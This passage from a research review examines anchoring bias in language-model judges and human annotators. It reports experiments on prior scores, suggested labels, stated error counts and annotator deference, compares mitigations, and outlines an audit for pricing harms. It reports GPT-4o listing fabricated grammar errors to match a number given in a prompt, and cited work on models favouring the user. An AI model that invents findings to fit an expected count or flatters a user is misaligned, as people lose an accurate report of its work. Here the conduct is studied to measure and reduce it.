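Each model scored each answer 100 times with each prompt, at four levels of randomness. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table shows how adding an earlier score to the plain prompt changed scores and pass rates. The intervals reflect how much each average depends on which answers were in the set.

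| Model | Change in score | 95 percent interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
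| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though for two of them the change was tiny. Llama-3.1-8B's change was indistinguishable from zero, and the small rises in the two larger Llama models' pass rates could be due to chance. Claude's scores fell the most on average, but the wide interval shows that the fall varied a lot between answers. Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of task.

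A score close to 5 has more room to fall than to rise, so any disturbance might have lowered it. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and answer whose average score on the plain prompt was between 3 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23, so the upper limit doesn't explain the whole effect.

The earlier scores were always below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would help a bad answer pass. It also can't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the prompt that included it also contained an attempt number and had a different layout. A prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place would have been a better comparison.

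### Does it matter how low the score was?

If the number itself has an effect, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with a single piece of creative writing, which they chose because the effect on it was large. The average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. So nearly a third of the fall occurred without any number in the prompt.

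Kapetanovic and colleagues also examined the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to the digits of its score. With the plain prompt, it gave "5" a probability of 93 percent. With an earlier score in the prompt, the probability of "4" was almost 100 percent, whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They describe this pattern as threshold-like, because the presence of an earlier score matters much more than its size. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed little or no change.

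However, the first digit is a coarse measure, because a score could rise from 4.1 to 4.7 without changing it. The average of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 also used decimals.

The size of the earlier score clearly mattered for another text, a summary about relativity. Each extra point on the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points (an anchoring index of 0.27). The threshold pattern may therefore be specific to one piece of writing rather than typical of GPT-4.1.

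### Bias or reasonable deference?

The earlier scores were arbitrary, but the prompt presented them as genuine, and the judges had no information to the contrary. A genuine score from a competent judge is an informative anchor. Kapetanovic and colleagues accept that their results show a lack of independence, not that models follow values they have been told are random.

We can compare the result for the summary with what reasonable deference would look like. Suppose a judge takes a weighted average of its own score and the earlier one:

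new score = (1 − w) × own score + w × earlier score.

GPT-4.1 gave the summary an average score of 4.245 with the plain prompt, and the four earlier scores averaged 2.475. With a weight (w) of 0.267, the formula predicts an average of 3.77, close to the actual average of 3.82. GPT-4.1 therefore behaved much like a judge who gives the earlier score about a quarter of the weight. If the earlier score had come from an equally reliable and independent judge of the same text, the right weight would have been a half.

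By that standard, the average shifts in the main experiment aren't excessive either. The earlier scores averaged about 2. If the models' own scores averaged about 4, Claude's fall of 0.706 implies a weight of about a third on the earlier scores, and GPT-4.1's fall implies a weight of about a fifth.

But the earlier score probably deserved less weight than that. The prompt called the text a revision, so the score most naturally belonged to a previous draft, whose faults the writer may have fixed. The creative-writing result is also harder to explain as deference, because a judge using the earlier score as evidence should respond differently to 1.0 and 3.9. The judge may have taken the score to mean only that the previous draft had failed, since all the scores were below the pass mark, but it would then have ignored most of the information in them.

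Even reasonable deference can be harmful if the people running the system want a second opinion. Suppose the first judge gives a text 2, and the second would give it 4 without seeing that score. The average is 3. If the second judge sees the first score and gives 3.5 instead, the average falls to 2.75, because the first judge's opinion now influences both scores. The judges also appear to agree more than they would have independently.

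I don't think we can tell from the experiment how much of the fall was due to bias. Telling some of the judges that the numbers were random would have given a clearer answer.

### A wrong label from an earlier classifier

A suggested label raises the same problem as an anchor, though it isn't strictly one because it isn't a number. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested labels on 441 real messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Choosing one of these labels is closer to judging harm than scoring a summary is, but it still doesn't measure how bad a message is.

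An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 222 of the messages wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 relabelled all 441, both with and without a wrong label in the prompt that was attributed to an earlier evaluation. For the messages the classifier had got wrong, the label in the prompt was the classifier's own. For the rest, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random.

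They also tried two changes to the prompt. One made the model analyse each criterion step by step before answering, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and anything else about revisions. The table shows how many messages GPT-4.1 labelled correctly without an earlier label and then with one.

| Prompt | Classifier was wrong (222) | Classifier was right (219) | All messages (441) |
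|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48, then 25 | 167, then 150 | 215, then 175 |
| Step by step | 82, then 50 | 149, then 137 | 231, then 187 |
| Warning | 66, then 50 | 163, then 163 | 229, then 213 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected roughly half as many of the classifier's mistakes when it saw the wrong label. Telling GPT-4.1 only that this was a re-evaluation had no such effect. In the second group, GPT-4.1 switched to the suggested wrong label on 17 (10.18 percent) of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly on its own.

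The warning worked fairly well here. It reduced the total loss from 40 messages to 16, and the share of correct labels that flipped to the suggested one fell to 4.3 percent. Step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's mistakes, with or without the wrong label, but it did not make GPT-4.1 less sensitive to that label. With this analysis, the total loss was 44 messages, and 13.4 percent of correct labels flipped.

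The suggested label was always wrong, so the test could measure only the harm from following it. In ordinary use, the label would sometimes be right. The classifier was correct on 50 percent of these messages and GPT-4.1 on 49 percent, so there was no obvious reason to trust one over the other. Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on 66 percent of the messages the classifier got wrong. Because the two systems shared many errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is correct.

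On the summary about relativity, the same two changes to the prompt had different results.

| Prompt | Score with no metadata | Score with an earlier score | Change | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total effect. Neither reduced the fall in scores, but the warning did remove the influence of the number's size, since the index dropped to about zero. The score still fell by almost half a point with the warning, so something else in the added text must have lowered it. Step-by-step reasoning made both measures worse. These figures come from one model and one text, so they are a weak basis for choosing a prompt.

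### Invented votes on hate speech

The most direct evidence on judgements of harmfulness comes from older models. In *Hate Personified* (2024), GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL decided whether social media posts were hateful. In one experiment, the prompt included a made-up figure for how many annotators had called the post hateful (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). Labels given after two different percentages agreed more when the percentages were closer, so the models were responding to the size of the number and not only to its presence.

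In another experiment, the prompt attributed a label to one person, described by a trait such as gender, religion or education. GPT-3.5 labelled 70 percent of posts hateful when the prompt said that a man had called the post hateful, and 44 percent when it said that a man had called it not hateful. For FlanT5-XXL, the figures were 53 percent and zero. About half the posts in the sample were hateful, so the "not hateful" label made FlanT5-XXL miss all of them.

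A vote by annotators would be good evidence if it were real, so some deference makes sense here too. But one stranger's opinion shouldn't completely outweigh the text of the post, as it did for FlanT5-XXL. This study also used yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't show how far an invented severity score would move a model's own score for the same post.

### Being told how many errors to find

An expected count can have an even stronger effect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models look for grammatical errors in 123 passages by learners of English. Each four-sentence passage contained three to seven errors, according to a human annotator. The prompt either gave no number or stated exactly how many errors the passage contained. In one version the stated number was too low by two, and in another it was too high by two.

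The table shows how far, on average, the number of errors each model reported was from the annotator's count. The last column gives the anchoring index.

| Model | No number given | Number too low | Number too high | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 | 0.88 |
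| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models came close to reporting whatever number the prompt gave. GPT-5.4 normally reported about seven more errors than the annotator, so even the number that was too high made it report fewer. The number in the prompt hardly changed what the Gemini models reported, but they also missed many errors with every prompt. Yang therefore doesn't treat their low scores as proof that they resist anchoring.

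Some models matched the number of errors given in the prompt by changing what they counted as an error. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it listed the same error and five false ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. It still missed the other three real errors. In another passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed eleven errors when given no number, but only two when the prompt gave the number as two.

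This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. The prompt stated the number as a fact and told the model to find all the errors, so a model that listed six may have been following instructions. Yang's experiment can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions, and it used only one run for each combination of model, passage and prompt.

In a follow-up with 83 passages, the models' scores for reporting the right count rose by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt gave the correct number of errors. Their scores for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04. Anyone who looked only at the count would think the models had become much better at finding errors. A prompt that gives the number of threats or insults in a conversation could create a similar false impression, though Yang tested only grammar.

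### When people check a model's labels

Developers often ask people to review a model's labels rather than label the data themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. The main part used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines during the pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 themes, such as "not wanting to get the virus", so they were interpreting what people said, not judging harm.

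Five annotators read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others were shown GPT-4's choices in a list, in a list labeled as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

Annotators who saw no suggestions chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, while those who saw its suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the format. Unanimous agreement with a suggested theme rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the options were already highlighted.

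The suggestions also changed which topics seemed common in the conversations. Annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only four excerpts when they worked alone, but to 19 when they saw GPT-4's list. A researcher using the second set of labels would conclude that data had been a common motive for getting vaccinated.

A model scores higher when developers test it against labels from people who saw its suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

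There was no independent answer key, so the higher figure could be partly justified. The themes were hard to apply, and GPT-4 may have identified some that people had missed. Annotators who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better, and did no worse on questions that checked their understanding.

But a second comparison suggests that people moved towards whichever model they saw. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models disagreed quite often (the F1 score between their labels was 0.62), so the annotators can't have been moving towards the same correct answers in both cases.

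Paying people for accuracy may not make them more careful with suggestions. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) studied people making bail decisions with advice from a machine. Paying them for accuracy did not change how sensitive they were to the advice, but paying them to follow it did.

### Evidence on hateful and toxic content

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, checked whether hints from a model had biased its annotators. The annotators had originally seen the model's labels and explanations, and then labelled 500 new items without them. Agreement between annotators was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without them, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect.

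This is some evidence that hints don't always make people's answers more alike, but it isn't a good test of anchoring because it measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether their labels moved towards the model's. The two sets also contained different items, and the annotators had already worked with the hints, which may have taught them to label hate speech as the model did. Reported agreement rose to 0.94 in both sets after the labels were filtered, but that shows only that the filter had a similar effect on both.

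*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that student annotators corrected many of the labels a model suggested. The researchers infer that the students were less likely to accept the model's mistakes. However, an annotator can correct many wrong labels and still accept some that she would not have chosen herself, and the number of corrections doesn't show how often that happened.

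In an experiment on toxic content in *ComplLLM* (2026), participants judged 28 conversations with different kinds of help from AI. Every participant also saw a label from earlier annotators, so the results can be used to compare the kinds of help but not to measure the label's influence.

No published experiment appears to have randomly given annotators a low or a high severity score before they rated the same harmful text.

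### When a shared starting point helps

Suggestions can also make ratings more consistent. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in English-to-German translations as minor or major, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a GPT-4-based system marked possible errors first. The translators could change, remove or add marks, and chose the final score themselves.

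| Measure | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share of errors marked as major | 37% | 46% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between different translators' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between the same translator's scores two months apart | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The marks made translators harsher by about five points, but they also made their scores more consistent. Part of the increase in agreement is unsurprising, because everyone was responding to the same marks, but it still has some value. If one translator notices an error and another misses it, their scores will differ even if they would consider it equally serious. Showing both of them the error removes that difference.

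The assisted scores may also have been more accurate, since they agreed more closely with a separate, more detailed expert evaluation than the unassisted scores did. Zouhar and colleagues also planted errors that the AI had not marked, to see whether translators still paid attention. Translators found 71 percent of these errors with the AI's help and 56 percent without it. However, translators with help were less likely to score the damaged translation below the original (76 percent compared with 86 percent).

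Translators kept 84 percent of the AI's marks in the document before a planted error and 73 percent in the document after it, which suggests that seeing the AI miss something made them more cautious.

Consistent scores can still share a bias. GPT-4 produced the AI's marks, and its own translations came first both in those marks and in the rankings of the translators who worked from them. GPT-4's translations may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign that their method favours systems built on the model that produces the marks. They recommend using two different models to reduce the problem.

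The choice of shared starting point would therefore matter when raters score harms. One reference case with a fixed value could give them the common scale that people lacked when they set punitive damages, while leaving them to decide where other harms belong on it. Suggesting a score for each harm might also increase agreement, but raters could be adopting the suggester's ranking.

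## Which ways of asking reduce anchoring?

Researchers have proposed many safeguards against anchoring, but they have mostly tested them on facts, forecasts or quality scores rather than valuations. The table shows the kind of evidence for each one. A dash means no known test.

| Way of asking | Tests on people | Tests on models |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out needless numbers | Every unanchored control group | Every unanchored control group |
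| Separate questions or calls | Punitive damages, without varying the anchor | Probabilities, without anchors |
| Warnings | Prices and sentences with openly random numbers, mixed results | Forecasts, labels and quality scores, mixed results |
| Step-by-step reasoning | – | Facts, forecasts and quality scores, mostly no help |
| Considering the opposite | A study from 2000 | – |
| Anchors from both directions | Unpleasant noises, the first anchor kept some influence | GPT-4, helped on 8 of 12 forecasts |
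| Several weighted estimates | Accuracy only | Facts, mixed results |
| Choices instead of open figures | Noise against pain, no detectable effect of the anchor | – |
| Bounded scales | Court cases, no reliable reduction | GPT-4o-mini, four problems |

### Keeping the number away from the rater

A number can't anchor a rater who never sees it. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe removing earlier scores from the prompt as the direct way to avoid exposure to them, though they didn't test it as a safeguard.

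To price a power cut, a rater needs to know how long it lasts and how many people it affects. She doesn't need the case number or the price someone else gave, and a developer can delete both from a model's prompt.

If a model has already seen the number, a fresh copy that hasn't seen it can answer instead. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on flattery rather than anchoring, using disputes in which one party was the user. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, asked a copy of the model for a verdict, and showed that verdict to the original. The two models accepted it in 85 and 79 percent of cases. They still favoured the user, but much less than after simpler interventions. When the models could choose whether to consult a copy, they rarely did,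 and they often gave it too little information. It is therefore probably safer for the developer to remove the number than to leave this to the model.

A rater's own earlier answers can also act as anchors. When people priced a series of unpleasant noises, their first price influenced the later ones. A model can avoid this if it is asked about each harm in a new conversation.

Separate calls can make a model's estimates inconsistent with each other. An-Sheng Jhang measured this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a November 2026 preprint covering six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one part, the models read about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck. They also estimated the probability that he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, which can't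 be higher. Across 20 such descriptions, Qwen3-8B rated the combined statement an average of 13 points higher than the single one when it judged them in separate calls, and about 3 points lower when it judged them together. gpt-oss-120b showed a similar reversal. The other four configurations made little or no error of this kind on average, even in separate calls.

A model that prices harms separately might likewise give a two-day power cut a lower price than a one-day cut. A developer could check for this by asking the model to compare pairs of harms in further calls that don't include the prices.

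### Instructions to ignore the anchor or think harder

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024, later published in a journal) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are now old, but the study compared several instructions on the same 62 questions from a forecasting game. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa during a beer festival. Each prompt included a first hint, such as the temperature on the previous Sunday (68°F), and some prompts for the Ottawa question added a prediction of 60°F or 76°F attributed to a named person at the game.

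Lou and Sun tried four instructions with GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the 12 questions with predictions of this kind. The table gives the average anchoring index, calculated from the shifts they report for each question.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
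| Reflect and correct the answer | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions clearly reduced anchoring. The prompts presented the predictions as expert opinions, so some deference was reasonable. But the models stayed close to the predictions even when told to ignore them.

Later tests of warnings have been more encouraging. A warning partly protected GPT-4.1 from wrong labels and earlier scores. Jhang also tested a warning against hindsight. Models estimated how likely an outcome was, then learned that it had happened and estimated what they would have predicted. An instruction to set the outcome aside lowered this second estimate by about 50 points in three of six configurations and by 1 to 11 points in the other three. With the instruction, the average second estimate was below the original forecast in five of the six, so a warning can also overcorrect. The instruction may have worked partly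 by clarifying the question, because a model without it could reasonably have put the chance of a known outcome near 100 percent.

For people, the closest thing to a warning is making it obvious that the anchor is random. An openly random anchor did not affect the prices Amsterdam students put on wine, but it did affect the sentences lawyers gave to defendants. People also tend to deny that an anchor influenced them, so many may see no need to correct for it.

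Longer reasoning hasn't worked reliably either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that the reasoning version was no less biased in any model family it tested. Huang and colleagues had two small models reason before answering, which helped on two-step questions but not with irrelevant numbers. Reasoning about a harm can also introduce new anchors. Pricing a week without water hour by hour could inflate a model's answer, as the $10-an-hour request inflated mock jurors' awards.

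*The Long Road to the Same Answer* had more success asking models to restate the anchor before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, though it rose for one model, DeepSeek-V3. If restating had no effect, all five questions would still move in the same direction about 6 percent of the time, so the method should be tested on more questions before anyone relies on it.

### Arguing against the anchor, or adding another

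Considering the opposite means listing reasons why an anchor might be wrong before giving an answer. For example, a rater who has seen a value of $900 for an hour without a vital service would list reasons why that is too much. Jhang cites a 2000 paper by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, which reported that this compensates for selective recall in people. If anchors work through recall, opposing reasons should help, but if anchors distort the scale, they may do little. Lou and Sun used a similar instruction to reflect, but they didn't specifically ask for reasons against the prediction.

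The method is harder to use for valuations than for facts. A rater who knows roughly how long rivers are can see that 70 miles is too short for the Mississippi. For an unfamiliar harm, she may not know whether the anchor is too high or too low, and telling her would give her a hint about the answer.

Lou and Sun had their best results when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. On 8 of the 12 questions, its answer was then close to the one it gave without either prediction, which lay between the two predictions.

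The method failed on the other four questions. For example, GPT-4 answered 6 on one question without a prediction and 10 with both predictions. When it had reasoned step by step with only one prediction or the other, its average answers were 9 and 11.7. The two predictions together seem to have acted like an anchor somewhere between them. Even the prompts without predictions included an outside number, in the first hint.

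A hypothetical harm has no known value to place the anchors around. A developer could place them around the price the model gives without an anchor, but could then just use that price. Showing people several anchors may not cancel the effect either. The students who saw 10, 50 and 90 cents still asked for different amounts at the end than those who saw the same amounts in reverse order.

### Five estimates instead of one

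People can sometimes improve a factual estimate by making it more than once and averaging the results. Jhang tested a version of this in which a model gives five estimates in a single answer, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right. For the birdwatching truck driver, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925 percent, almost the same as the 2 percent it gave when asked for one figure.

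To test for anchoring, Jhang used 50 factual questions and attributed the anchors to either a random number generator or a reliable source. The table gives average logarithmic indices and the share of trial answers that were correct without an anchor.

| Configuration | Correct without anchor | Random, one figure | Random, five estimates | Reliable source, one figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
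| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.039 | 0.197 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.946 | 0.338 | −0.37 |

Asking for five estimates reduced the average effect of a random number by almost two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and increased it fivefold in gpt-oss-120b, but both changes could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from −1.99 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.79 to 1.10 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B's starting index of 0.946 could also be due to chance.

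The estimates are so imprecise partly because the high anchor was only 2.25 times the low one. If a model happens to give an answer ten times larger after one anchor than after the other, the index for that question is ±ln(10)/ln(2.25), or about ±2.8. A few such values can dominate the average of 50 questions.

Five estimates from one call aren't independent, since the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Asking for several estimates can also make answers worse. On probability problems with known solutions, four models had an average error of 5.1 points when they gave one figure and 10.5 points when they gave several with weights.

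A weighted average of prices is also sensitive to extreme estimates. If a model gives a 5 percent weight to a price of $10,000, that price alone adds $500 to the average. Averaging the logarithms of the prices would limit this effect.

### Small effects on familiar facts

Most of the indices for random numbers in Jhang's study are close to zero, but this is weak evidence of how the same models would value a harm. A model can ignore any number in the prompt if it has already learned the answer, such as the height of a building.

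If a model has learned the answers to eight of ten questions, its anchoring index might be 0 on those eight and 0.5 on the other two, for an average of 0.10. But if it has no settled value for any of the harms it must assess, 0.5 is a better guide than the average to how much anchors will affect its answers.

To account for this, Jhang's preregistered rules excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini configurations from the main anchoring tests because they had answered too many trial questions correctly. Jhang also dropped 19 questions, including some about preferences and compensation, from an existing set because they had no factual answer. This made sense because the study placed its anchors around true values, but it removed the questions most like valuations.

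Knowing the answers doesn't explain all the small effects. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved a long way towards the same numbers when the prompt attributed them to a reliable source, so they can't have been certain of every answer. Both models seem to have disregarded the random numbers because of their source. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers didn't shift on average towards either the random numbers or the attributed ones, as we would expect if it knew the answers. These results don't show whether a model would disregard a random number if it had no estimate of its own.

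### Choices and scales with anchors of their own

Changing the elicitation format (how a question asks for a value) can remove one anchor and introduce another. Respondents can choose between two harms without giving a figure, and the anchor had no detectable effect on such choices in the noise experiment. But these choices don't reveal a price unless one option is a sum of money, and that sum can act as an anchor, as the prices did in the seabird survey.

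A price list avoids singling out one sum, but its highest price may still influence the answer. Suppose a rater has little idea what an hour without a vital service is worth. On a list from $0 to $100, she might switch from no to yes near the middle, at $50. If the list ran to $1,000, she might switch at $500. Her answer would then rise in proportion to the highest price, giving a logarithmic index of 1. Sellers ask for more when they know that the randomly drawn price could be unrealistically high, which is some evidence for this concern. Researchers can measure the effect by randomly varying the top of the list.

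Bounded scales can have the same problem. A rater may put an average harm in the middle of a 0–10 scale, but whether a broken wrist is average depends on what 10 stands for. The endpoints therefore need fixed descriptions. Even with those, an arbitrary earlier score can shift a rating, as it did with GPT-4.1.

Shortening the scale has had mixed results. In Jhang's pilot with four problems, GPT-4o-mini's probability estimates were 3.3 points higher after a high anchor than after a low one on a 0–100 scale, but only 0.9 points higher on a 0–13 scale. In a larger test with four models, answers on shorter scales repeated a number from the prompt much less often. But once Jhang converted them to percentages, they matched the prompt's figures about as often as answers on the longer scale did, and their average error was at least 6.8 points larger. A shorter scale may therefore change which numbers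 a model writes without making its judgement more independent.

### A worked audit for the price of a harm

No format reliably prevents anchoring, so a developer who wants an AI rater (a language model that assigns values or scores) to price harms could test it on those harms. The developer would first ask for each price in a new conversation, leaving out unnecessary numbers. For example, the model might give $200 as the amount a typical adult would need to make up for a day without running water.

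This unanchored price serves as a control, but it isn't enough. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg and colleagues compare a plain question with one that adds both a number and a request to compare the answer with it. A difference between the two could come from either addition. The audit therefore needs two more versions of the prompt:

- **Random anchor:** The prompt explains that a random number generator produced a dollar amount, asks whether the right payment is higher or lower, and then asks for the payment.
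- **Matched irrelevant number:** The same digits appear in the same place as a file number, without a dollar sign or a comparison.

For each harm, the generator picks several anchors between a tenth of the unanchored price and ten times that price. This keeps the anchors plausible but far enough apart to limit the noise that affected Jhang's results. The developer then fits a regression to the answers:

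ln(price) = level for that harm + β × ln(anchor) + error.

The regression has a separate level for each harm so that a high value given to a worse harm is not attributed to a high anchor. The slope, β, is the average logarithmic anchoring index. In the invented results below, the generator happened to pick the two ends of the range for every harm.

| Harm | No anchor | Anchor at a tenth | Anchor at ten times | Log index |
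|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day without running water | $200 | $160 | $320 | 0.15 |
| Missed flight | $400 | $400 | $400 | 0 |
| Week without a phone | $500 | $400 | $500 | 0.05 |
| Broken wrist | $5,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | 0.30 |

The slope β is 0.125, so an anchor ten times as large raises the average price by a third. If the slope for the file numbers is close to zero, the effect depends on presenting the number as a possible price. If it is also 0.125, any stray number could change the prices, and the developer would have to remove all such numbers. Comparing the file-number prompt with the plain one also shows whether the extra sentence changes prices by itself.

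If the model sometimes answers that no sum would be enough, the developer should count those answers separately for high and low anchors instead of dropping them.

The developer also has to decide in advance how much anchoring is acceptable. If stray numbers could vary a hundredfold, they could change a price by 58 percent at an index of 0.10 and by 26 percent at 0.05. A developer who needs to distinguish harms that differ by a factor of two might therefore set the tolerance at 0.05. The model would then pass only if the whole 95 percent interval for β lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

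Jhang's results show why the interval matters as well as the average. The preprint treats 0.10 as the smallest index of interest. With that as the tolerance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would narrowly pass for random numbers on factual questions, because its interval runs from −0.07 to just under 0.10. gpt-oss-120b averages only 0.04 but would not pass, because its interval runs from −0.92 to 0.97.

The invented audit is also inconclusive. With only four harms, the interval for β runs from about −0.09 to 0.34. If 40 harms gave the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.08 to 0.17, and the model would clearly fail.

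Asking about the same four harms again and again wouldn't narrow the interval nearly as much. The uncertainty has two sources, differences between harms and differences between repeated answers about one harm:

standard error of β = √(b²/H + w²/(H × R)).

Here b is the standard deviation of the true index across harms, w is the variation in the measured index from one pair of answers to the next, H is the number of harms, and R is the number of pairs of answers for each harm. Increasing R shrinks only the second term. Suppose b is 0.13, w is 0.05, and the developer can collect 400 pairs of answers.

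| Harms | Pairs of answers per harm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.065 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.007 |

Repeating a prompt is least useful when a model always gives the same answer. In Lou and Sun's prompts without predictions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave one answer 30 times in a row in 78 of 108 cases. When Jhang repeated 40 factual prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same figure again for 37 of them, but gpt-oss-120b did so for only 14. A few repeats are enough to show whether a model's answers vary, and the developer would do better to use the remaining calls to test new harms. Those harms should differ in kind, because 40 versions of a power cut may all be easy to anchor for the same reason.
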